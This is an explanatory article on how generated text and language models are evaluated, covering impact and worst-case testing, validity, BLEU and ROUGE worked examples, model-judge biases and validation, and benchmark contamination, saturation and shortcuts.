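# Evaluating Language Generation Beyond Automatic Benchmarks: Impact Studies, Qualitative Methods and Worst-Case Testing

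## Kinds of evaluation for generated text

Natural language generation (NLG) is the production of text in human languages, such as English or Chinese, by a computer program. According to Ehud Reiter's textbook *Natural Language Generation* (2025), the first program to write weather forecasts in regular operation went into use in 1992. Early systems followed rules that people wrote by hand. Most generated text now comes from large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word and that can respond to almost any request in ordinary language. Evaluating an NLG system means finding out how well it does the job people want it for.

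A hospital might consider offering its patients a system that writes medical advice. A patient types that they have had a headache and a stiff neck since the morning, and the system explains what the cause may be and whether to see a doctor today, next week or not at all. The hospital would want to know whether the advice is accurate and complete, whether patients who read it make better decisions than they would have made without it, and whether it could ever seriously hurt someone. A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others, which is why there are several kinds of evaluation.

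### Scoring the text and measuring its effect

The most common tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a system's answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, one of its examples, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school mathematics word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

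An automatic metric is a formula or program that scores a text without a human reader. Exact matching works for sums, but medical advice has no single correct wording, so many metrics compare the system's text with a reference text, such as a doctor's answer to the same question. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and short word sequences that the two texts share. Researchers can also use a second language model, known as a model judge, or human graders, who may rate texts on a scale, rank them, or mark individual errors.

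Researchers call all of these methods intrinsic because they examine the text itself. An extrinsic evaluation measures a system's effect on something outside it, usually how well people carry out a task. For the medical system, a researcher could describe an illness to 200 volunteers, show the system's advice to half of them, and count how many in each half choose the right place for care.

Testing how well people perform a task with a generated text is much more work than running a metric, but it is worth doing because the two kinds of evaluation can disagree. Anja Belz collected examples in *That's Nice . . . What Can You Do With It?* (2009). Law and colleagues found that doctors rated graphs of medical data higher than written descriptions of the same data, yet did better on a diagnostic test when they had the descriptions. In another experiment, people rated over-long descriptions as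 highly as concise ones but were worse at using them to pick out the object described. Belz and Albert Gatt tested fifteen generation systems on eight intrinsic measures and three measures of task performance. The intrinsic measures agreed strongly with one another, but any significant relation they had to task performance was negative.

The experiment with fifteen systems is the most troubling of these, because researchers usually judge a metric by whether it agrees with other intrinsic measures. They check metrics against human ratings, which, as Belz points out, nobody checks. Belz chose these cases to support an argument, so they show that the two kinds of evaluation can disagree but not how often they do.

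Reiter (2025), in *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, defines impact evaluation as deploying a system and measuring how key performance indicators (KPIs) change in real use. A KPI is an outcome that users care about for its own sake, such as hours spent, mistakes made or patients who recover. Two studies of software that summarises conversations between doctors and patients show how impact evaluation differs from extrinsic evaluation. In 2022, Francesco Moramarco and colleagues had clinicians listen to mock consultations with an actor as the patient, correct the computer's summaries, and record how long the corrections took. This was an extrinsic evaluation on a test set. In 2024, Moramarco timed doctors as they corrected summaries of their own consultations with real patients during a normal working day, which made it an impact evaluation. The two studies measured nearly the same thing,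 but only in the second did the result have real consequences.

A system can pass an intrinsic test but make little difference in use. In *Solving the Task but Not the Problem*, Daniel Braun (2026) studied software that sorted customer emails by topic with 90% accuracy on test data. He found no clear evidence that using it helped a company's support staff deal with emails faster.

### Average case and worst case

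Most evaluations report an average score. Reiter's textbook shows the problem with this using four one-sentence weather forecasts, each scored for readability out of ten. Three score 9, 9 and 10, but the fourth, "Tomorrow will be a moderate day with dry temperatures", scores 4. The mean is 8 and the minimum is 4. Which figure matters depends on how the text will be used. In a weather app, for example, an occasional odd sentence is tolerable.

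*NLG Evaluation: Past, Present, Future* (Reiter, 2026) describes a medical model whose output is good 99.9% of the time and harmful 0.1% of the time, and calls this unacceptable. Suppose a grader gives every good answer 10 and every harmful one 0. The model's mean score is a nearly perfect 9.99, but if 200,000 patients use it once each, about 200 of them receive harmful advice. A system that scored 9.5 on every answer would have a lower mean but would be a much better choice for a hospital.

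Average and worst-case performance also require different tests. To estimate an average, a researcher needs a representative sample of the questions that patients ask. To find the worst case, the researcher has to search for failures, using odd inputs that a sample would probably miss and inputs from people who want the system to misbehave. The lowest score in a test set, like the 4 in the weather example, is only the worst result found so far.

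### Three kinds of validity

Any of these evaluations can mislead, and psychologists have long-established terms for how this happens. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose the hospital tests its system on multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing exam. A high score is evidence that the system can pick out correct medical facts. But the hospital wants to claim that the system advises worried people well, and the exam doesn't test whether it can make sense of a vague complaint or explain a risk in plain words.

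*Internal validity* is the extent to which a study shows that the system, and not something else, caused the difference the researchers saw. If the hospital introduces the system in March and emergency visits have fallen by June, the system's advice may have caused the drop, or the flu season may have ended. Randomly choosing which patients get access removes this doubt, because the flu season then affects both groups alike.

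*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds elsewhere. A result might have to generalize to other populations, settings, times and measures (*AI Psychometrics*, 2026). A trial in which healthy students read symptoms off a card may poorly predict what happens with an eighty-year-old in pain or with the following year's model.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) stresses that these are parallel requirements. Even when a study leaves little doubt that the system caused an improvement, the improvement may not appear anywhere else. In practice, researchers often have to trade one kind of validity for another. Babytalk was a project that generated summaries of the records of babies in intensive care. Reiter, who worked on it, recalls that its psychologists and doctors wanted different experiments. The psychologists preferred controlled, artificial settings, where fewer other factors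 could interfere. The doctors did not trust artificial settings and wanted to see the system in real clinical use. The project ran both kinds of study.

### How practice changed from 1990 to 2026

Researchers in this field did not always run experiments. Reiter looked back through papers from the International Natural Language Generation conference and found that none of the 25 from 1990 contained a structured quantitative test of a hypothesis. Researchers instead supported their ideas with arguments from linguistics or engineering. Kathleen McCoy and colleagues, for instance, proposed combining two theories of grammar, arguing that this handled links between distant parts of a sentence better and made grammars easier to build, but they gave no numbers. In a much larger survey, *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026) searched 24,291 papers on text generation for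 signs of evaluation. In each five-year period before 1990, between 38% and 83% of papers reported none, and the share dropped below 20% only after 2005.

By 2000 the conference had 38 papers and a mixture of evaluation methods, including human ratings, metrics and tests of task performance, with no agreed standard. By 2010 there were standards, and many of that year's 37 papers were entries in shared tasks, competitions in which every team runs its system on the same data and the organisers score the results. In the wider field of language processing, reviewers expected BLEU scores in a translation paper and ROUGE scores in a summarisation paper, while generation researchers still insisted on human ratings. Belz thought at the time that the field had gained "comparability at the price of diversity", because extrinsic tests had almost disappeared. By 2020 evaluation had become a research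 subject of its own, and both of the conference's best-paper awards went to papers on it.

Language models then created problems for the standard methods. Reiter notes that comparing generated text with a human-written reference makes little sense when the generated text may be better. Nearly all output is now fluent, so evaluators now focus more on accuracy, omissions and whether a text suits its context. Test items published on the internet may also have been in a model's training data (data contamination), so some researchers now keep their test sets private. In response to these problems, researchers made more use of model judges and of experts who mark specific faults in a text. Meanwhile, medical researchers began to evaluate language models by their field's standards, including randomised trials.

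The two big counts disagree on how widely model judges are used. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers and found model judges in 46% of those from 2025, compared with 43% for human evaluation. Automatic metrics appeared in about 95% of all papers since 2020. Schmidtová and colleagues found model judges in only 224 papers from 2025, roughly one in eight when calculated from their other figures, and saw no decline in human evaluation over the past decade.

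The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the search methods. Schmidtová and colleagues matched keywords and tuned the patterns to avoid false hits, so they will have missed some uses of model judges. Yang and colleagues had language models read the full papers and aimed to find every use. People who checked 110 of those papers agreed with the models about model judges in 95% of cases, so the higher figure is probably more accurate. In both counts, almost no papers used model judges before 2023.

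### Reiter's case for a different mix

Reiter argues that the field should go beyond measuring performance on test sets, and that impact, qualitative and safety evaluation should all be far more common by 2036 than they are now.

Impact evaluation matters because large numbers of people now use these systems, and a test score is at best indirect evidence of how the systems affect them. Researchers may also tune a system to a test set in ways that don't help its users. Reiter's main example closely resembles the hospital's problem. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, language models did well on health scenarios when given the scenario directly and when another model played the patient. They did much worse with human users, who often explained themselves in a confused way. By Reiter's definition this is not quite an impact evaluation, since the participants were working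 from scenarios and the system was not in ordinary use. Reiter grants that real patients with their own complaints would be ideal. Reiter estimates that full impact studies make up about 0.1% of papers in the field's main archive.

Qualitative evaluation means close analysis of a small number of items, such as interviews, user comments or individual errors. In the June 2026 blog post *Future of NLG evaluation*, Reiter says that it can reveal how people react to a system in messy conditions, and that its findings may still hold after the model is replaced. A benchmark score becomes outdated when the next model comes out, but if interviews showed that patients leave out embarrassing symptoms, that would probably still be true of the next model's users.

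Reiter observes that safety matters to everyone who uses a language generation system, whereas small differences in performance interest mainly the companies and academics who build these systems. Safety is also harder to test than performance because it involves worst cases and deliberate attacks. Reiter expects that evaluating it will require monitoring systems in use as well as running experiments.

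This is one researcher's position, from a short paper for a symposium in honour of Reiter's own career, and the part about 2036 is partly a forecast and partly a wish. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Reality Check*, that conventional evaluation is badly suited to the human and social factors that matter in schools, hospitals and workplaces. Schmidtová and colleagues state the practical objection that developers need quick, cheap feedback after every change to a system and cannot run a human study each time.

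In the 2025 article, Reiter credits test sets with driving progress in speech recognition and machine translation, and says that not every paper needs an impact study. Theoretical and speculative papers do not need one, but papers that propose systems for real-world use should include one "at least some of the time". In the blog post, Reiter says "A bit of this is OK" about average scores on artificial benchmarks. Reiter expects that most evaluations will still use simpler and cheaper methods in 2036. Reiter wants a different balance of methods and more careful experiments. The care comes first, because a poorly designed experiment is meaningless whatever it is meant to measure.

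## How automatic metrics and model judges score text

### BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares the n-grams of a generated text (the candidate) with those of its reference. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, so "aspirin" is a 1-gram and "take aspirin" is a 2-gram.

For each n-gram length, the program computes precision, the fraction of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It clips the number of matches, so each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference mentions aspirin once, the candidate "aspirin aspirin aspirin" has a 1-gram precision of one third, instead of the perfect precision it would have without clipping.

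Precision alone would favour very short texts, since the single word "aspirin" would still score perfectly. BLEU therefore has a brevity penalty. If the candidate has *c* words and the reference has *r*, the penalty is 1 when the candidate is at least as long as the reference and $e^{1-r/c}$ when it is shorter. The final score is the geometric mean of the precisions multiplied by the penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{penalty} \times (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{1/N}$$

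The usual version uses n-grams up to length four and pools the counts over a whole test set. A single sentence and n-grams up to length two are enough to show what can go wrong.

Suppose a doctor's reference text is "the patient should not take aspirin", and a system writes "the patient should take aspirin". All five of the system's words are in the reference, so the 1-gram precision is 1. Three of its four word pairs are also in the reference (all but "should take"), so the 2-gram precision is 0.75. The system's sentence is one word shorter than the reference, which gives a penalty of $e^{1-6/5}$, or 0.82. The BLEU score is 0.82 × √(1 × 0.75), about 0.71. A second system writes "aspirin must be avoided by this patient", which is what the doctor meant. This sentence shares two words with the reference but no word pair, so its 2-gram precision is 0 and its BLEU score is 0.

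ROUGE divides the number of matching n-grams by the number in the reference instead of the candidate, so it measures how much of the reference appears in the candidate. The dangerous sentence contains five of the reference's six words and scores 0.83 on 1-grams, while the safe one scores 0.33.

Defenders of BLEU could argue that it should be used only on large sets of sentences, where such accidents might average out. Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) tested this by collecting 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter took his thresholds from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure a stand-in, such as the amount of virus in the blood, instead of how long patients live. A correlation of 0.85 or more counted as high, and 0.70 to 0.85 as medium. Most correlations were medium or high when researchers used BLEU to compare whole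 machine translation systems, but they were poor for individual translations and for language generation outside translation.

Even for whole translation systems, BLEU's agreement with human rankings varied widely from year to year. Each year from 2007 to 2016, a translation competition compared the two for systems that translated news from German to English. The correlation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For English to German, it was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Some of this variation may be noise, since Reiter included studies with as few as five systems. But a researcher with a new set of systems had no way to know whether BLEU would match human rankings. Reiter concluded that developers could use BLEU to weed out bad ideas while building a translation system, but that researchers should not use it as their main evidence for a scientific claim.

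These correlations come from systems that predate large language models, and BLEU has since become a worse measure. A perfect score requires the same words as the reference, so improving on the reference usually lowers the score. Suppose the reference is a doctor's answer to a patient's question about a headache, "take paracetamol and rest". A system that repeats this scores 1. A system that writes "take paracetamol and rest but go to hospital if your neck becomes stiff" gives better advice but scores about 0.28, because most of its words aren't in the reference. Even when a system's answer is only as good as the doctor's, its score depends on how closely the wording matches.

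*Challenges in Evaluating LLMs* (Reiter, 2024) accepts reference-based metrics for language models only where the experimenter can show that the reference texts are very good. Many are not, because crowdworkers or overworked novices wrote them. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a review of 257 papers, cites evidence that metrics can favour machine-written text over human text.

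### What a model judge does

A model judge doesn't need a reference text, and it can take account of a word like "not". The researcher writes a prompt that contains the text to grade, any source material, and a rubric, which describes what to look for and how to score it. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used a typical prompt for absolute grading, where the judge scores one text at a time. The prompt contained an instruction to rate a summary from 1 to 5 and reply with a single digit, followed by the definition of one quality, such as coherence, the news article, and the summary. Narayanan calculated the score by averaging the five digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of using the single digit. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "5" give a score of 4.4.

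Medical rubrics are more specific. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviews 134 studies, which used criteria such as factual accuracy, completeness, safety and empathy. In one study, the judge scored medical answers from 1 to 5 for safety, considering whether they avoided harmful advice and referred people to a professional when appropriate. Other researchers split a text into single claims and have the judge check each one against the patient's records.

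In pairwise grading, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) asked the judge for a verdict of "A", "B" or "tie", along with its reasoning, in a format a program can read. One version of the prompt included a rubric with five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning), each scored from 1 to 5. The judge gave its verdict separately, so the verdict did not have to follow from the scores.

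According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), judges are better at comparing two outputs than at grading one on its own. A developer checking whether a new version beats the old one should therefore probably compare their outputs in pairs. But a pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either output is good enough, so one system can still win when a hospital compares two that both give dangerous advice.

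### Known biases

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of this, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was off by 19 points. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, giving almost exactly the same verdicts when the researchers ran it again. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability does not show that a judge is unbiased, although researchers often report it as evidence of reliability.

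Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was off by 12.5 points in Norman and colleagues' test. But Soumik used pairs of identical answers, which is probably too easy a test because a judge can detect that the answers match and declare a tie.

The two studies also disagree about *length bias*, the tendency to favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found practically no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict for any of their judges. Soumik expanded answers to nearly three times their length without trying to improve them. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing the longer answer, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answer. Soumik's is the better test of bias, despite having only 50 pairs of original and expanded answers,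 because length and quality vary together in ordinary answers and a correlation cannot separate them.

The largest bias Soumik found was towards formatting. When two answers had the same content but only one used headings and bullet points, four of the five judges strongly favoured the formatted one. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A developer could therefore raise a system's score by adding bullet points.

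Judges may also favour text written by themselves or by related models, which researchers call *self-preference*. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this in judges that assess answers about images. In Soumik's results, judges often favoured one model family, but it wasn't always their own. Li and colleagues describe a related problem that may matter more in medicine. If a judge and the system it grades come from the same family, they may have learned the same error, and the judge will then mark it as correct. Hiding the system's name doesn't prevent this. Using a judge from another family is a better precaution, though models from different companies may still share some errors.

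The standard remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik combined this with a rubric and a request for step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71% agreement, the highest in the study, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were too small to distinguish from chance.

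### How often judges agree with experts

The simplest measure of a judge is the percentage of items on which it agrees with a human, but this can be very misleading. Suppose that 90 out of 100 medical answers are safe and a judge calls all of them safe. It agrees with the doctors 90% of the time and has found none of the dangerous answers. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

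$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. In the example both are 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

Li and colleagues found 13 healthcare studies that reported how often model judges agreed with experts. The rate ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Ten studies reported kappa, which ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. Judges did best on narrow tasks with explicit rubrics. In one study, a judge checked 13,290 statements in summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89% of them. Judges did worse on counselling, where the criteria are more subjective, and on some qualities of clinical summaries, including whether they contained invented facts.

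The level of agreement among experts limits how closely we can expect a model judge to agree with them, so the best studies measure both. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, had six people label whether responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 against the combined labels of five experts, within the range for pairs of experts. For tasks like these, a model judge seems a reasonable substitute for another human rater.

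A judge can also agree with an expert about as well as two experts agree with each other and still be unreliable. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify what happened to a model's original claim after a user disagreed with it. With four possible labels, the judge's kappa against an expert was 0.52, and the kappa between two experts was 0.54. The low agreement between the experts suggests that the task was hard, but the judge also matched them on only 45% of the items where they agreed, which were presumably the clearer ones. This rose to 85% when the labels were reduced to whether the model had kept or dropped its claim, so the judge was good enough only for this coarser distinction.

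Descriptions of agreement also need checking against the numbers. *AppellateGen* (2026) reports "substantial agreement" between a model judge and legal experts on the outcomes of 50 appeal cases, but the kappa was 0.45, which most researchers would call moderate.

Norman and colleagues' results depend heavily on the choice of test. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs that human experts have compared, their judges typically agreed with the experts on about 83% of pairs but had kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it. With three equally common verdicts (A, B and tie), 83% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. They calculated the percentage without the pairs that experts had called ties. If they kept those pairs for kappa, the judges may be fairly good at picking the better answer but bad at recognising when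 two answers are equally good.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B predicted people's preferences about equally well on MT-Bench, with kappas of 0.49 and 0.47. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, they scored 0.88 and 0.28. A hospital that chose its judge by how well it predicts people's preferences could easily choose one that is poor at recognising wrong answers.

It also matters which humans provide the labels, so a reported correlation with human ratings means little unless the researcher says whose ratings they were. Narayanan used 1,600 news summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. A larger judge did not close the gap, and the experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings just as badly. The crowdworkers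 weren't answering at random, since they agreed with one another quite well, but their ratings contained no detectable information about which system had written a summary, which is the information most evaluations are meant to provide. The two groups also worked under different procedures, so expertise may not be the only cause of the difference.

### Validating a judge

Reiter complains that many researchers use model judges without checking that they work for the task at hand. The check requires people to label a sample of the same kind of text that the judge will grade. (The labels are only as good as the people and the instructions, a problem that belongs to human annotation in general.)

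The first step in building a model judge is to decide what counts as a good answer. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who build judges, including what the criteria miss, whether the test set has hard cases, and how they decided to stop adjusting the prompt. Anyone who tries enough prompts on the same labelled examples will find one that fits them by luck, so *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises tuning the judge on one set of labelled items and validating it on another.

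The validation items should be a random sample of the texts that the judge will grade. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of having experts rate whichever items are convenient, finding that the judge agrees well with them, and then replacing the experts with the judge.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 answers from its advice system. It draws 200 at random, and doctors label each one acceptable or unacceptable without seeing the judge's verdict. They accept 180 and reject 20. The judge accepts 162 of the 180 acceptable answers, so its *sensitivity* is 0.9. It rejects 14 of the 20 unacceptable ones, so its *specificity* is 0.7.

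Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show what such errors do to a score. If the true share of acceptable answers is θ, the judge will on average accept a share of 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). A system with 50% acceptable answers will appear to have 60%, and one with 90% will appear to have 84%. The judge makes the bad system look better and the good system look worse, so a real difference of 40 points shrinks to 24. To recover the true share from the judge's raw score *p*, Lee and colleagues use a formula from medical screening:

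$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

If the judge accepts 84% of the hospital's answers, this gives (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 90%. The denominator measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. If it is close to zero, the judge is nearly useless, even with a correction.

The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the hospital has only estimated the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval that extends between seven and eight points on either side of 90%, however many answers the judge grades. But the doctors labelled 180 of the 200 answers acceptable, which is also 90%, with a margin of error of only about four points. In this case the hospital would do better to use the doctors' labels alone.

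Combining the human labels with the judge's scores could give a slightly better estimate still. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses the human-labelled sample to estimate the judge's average error and then corrects the judge's scores on everything else. The benefit depends on the squared correlation between judge and human scores. Here that is about 0.24, which makes the 200 labels as informative as about 260 at best. If it is below 0.2, the paper advises discarding the judge's scores or improving the judge and validating it again. Researchers should apply the correction even when agreement looks excellent.

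A judge saves more work when the hospital uses it repeatedly, for example to test every new version of the system without calling back the doctors. Lee and colleagues' formula suits this case because it stays valid when the share of good answers changes, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. These could change if a new version of the system makes new kinds of mistakes, or if the company that runs the judge updates it, which it may do without notice. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge's agreement with human annotators fell from a kappa of 0.78 to 0.24 when the researchers altered the medical concepts it was checking. The hospital would need doctors to label a fresh random sample after any major change to the system or the judge.

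## Why a high benchmark score may not predict usefulness

Suppose the hospital's advice system correctly answers 92% of the questions in a medical exam benchmark, and nobody disputes the scoring. The hospital still has to decide what the score implies for its patients. The test questions may be flawed, developers may have raised the score in ways that don't help anyone, and patients may use the system quite differently from how it was tested.

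### Contamination

Most benchmarks are on the internet, as is much of the text used to train language models. A model's training data may therefore include the test questions and their answers, so the model can repeat answers that it could not have worked out. If a model can answer 60% of new exam questions but has memorised the answers to 30% of those in the benchmark, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%. The 60% figure is more relevant to medical use, because patients bring new cases.

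The simplest check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. When researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, performance dropped significantly. Bean and colleagues conclude that contamination has probably helped raise GSM8K scores over the years. The comparison assumes that the new questions are no harder than the old ones. A review by Dhar and colleagues lists another check, which uses the order of the questions. If a model assigns a clearly higher probability to the published order than to random shufflings of the same questions, it was very likely trained on the file.

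In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI explained why it dropped a popular benchmark in which models fix problems in real open-source software. Many companies train their models on code from the same projects, and all the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce original fixes written by human programmers.

Bean and colleagues think benchmark contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. Filtering exact copies of test questions from the training data is not enough, because a model can also benefit from partial answers or closely related material.

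### Saturation

A score of 92% is also little help in choosing a system if four rivals score between 90% and 92%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. They studied 60 text benchmarks, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the standard error of that gap, which is roughly how far it would vary by chance:

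$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error}}$$

*S* is 1 when the top five models tie, and it approaches 0 as their scores move apart. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level that Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. A standard error normally shrinks as the number of questions grows, but these benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands. To stop the largest from distorting the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. Suppose the top five systems score between 90% and 92% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Treating it as if it had 32 questions gives a standard error of 7.2 points and an *S* of 0.93, which is very high. Using all 1,000 gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an *S* of 0.09, which is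 low. When they tried the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same category. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it would count a benchmark as saturated even if its top five models were all stuck at 30%.

Saturation affected 55% of benchmarks over five years old and 43% of those under two, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this partly follows from the saturation formula. Benchmarks that experts assembled also seemed less saturated than others of a similar age.

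If the top models all score close to 100% on a valid test, they have probably mastered the task, but scores can also level off because the test is broken. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI published its analysis. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the tasks, all of which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so faulty tests could explain most of the remaining failures. A model that scored 95% would probably have had to guess or remember what the faulty tests required.

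### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern in the test items that lets a model find the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, if the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct, a model can score well by picking it.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts by asking four leading models questions about images and videos from six benchmarks, without including the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images.

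This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scored 80% with the scans could keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing. The results for MedXpertQA-MM are more informative because each question has five options, so guessing would give only 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 44% without images and 65.5% with them, so it was getting a lot from the text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% without images and 78% with them, so about half of its accuracy depended on the images. Using the text is sometimes legitimate, since some medical questions also describe the case in words.

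The same researchers then trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 practice questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's private test questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison is unfair to the other models, which presumably hadn't trained on the practice questions, but it shows that a system can come top of this test without seeing an X-ray. Keeping the test questions private did not prevent this, because they contained the same patterns as the public ones.

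Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check probably misses many such questions, because GPT-5.1 did worse with this instruction than when researchers left the image out without telling it.

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter remedy, B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the models under comparison can answer without the image. It removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks, and the ranking of the models changed on two of them. But B-Clean also deletes good questions, because a model can guess the answer. If three models guess independently among five options, there is a 49% chance that at least one is right. Every model guessed wrongly on the questions that survive, so these may include many with misleading wording. On the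 cleaned version of MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15% even with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores mean little on their own and recommend them only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

The hospital should worry about this behaviour outside tests too. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose skin photographs that did not exist, melanoma was among its most common answers. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could be told they have melanoma.

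### Weak construct validity

A benchmark with none of these faults may still measure the wrong thing. To see how well designers guard against this, Bean and colleagues studied 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, then a language model to screen out most of those. Twenty-nine experts made the final selection and reviewed the papers.

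About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These counts involve a lot of judgement, and when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a chance-corrected scale like kappa. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

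Benchmark developers also often use whatever questions are easily available, which can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

Psychologists check construct validity partly by comparing different tests, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies this to benchmarks. Models that do well on one test of mathematical reasoning should tend to do well on others (convergent validity), and scores on these tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two tests of how clearly a system explains medical risk ranked the same systems very differently,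 the hospital would have reason to doubt at least one of them. Only 35% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with others for a similar ability.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers precisely define the ability they want to measure, test for other skills that could affect the score, sample questions properly, and study models' errors. They judge GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but are more doubtful of it as evidence of logical reasoning, because its problems also require arithmetic and reading comprehension. The same caution applies to the hospital's 92%.

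### Optimising for the score

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A benchmark score might track usefulness quite well until developers start trying to raise it. They will then find some changes that make the system more useful and others that improve only the score.

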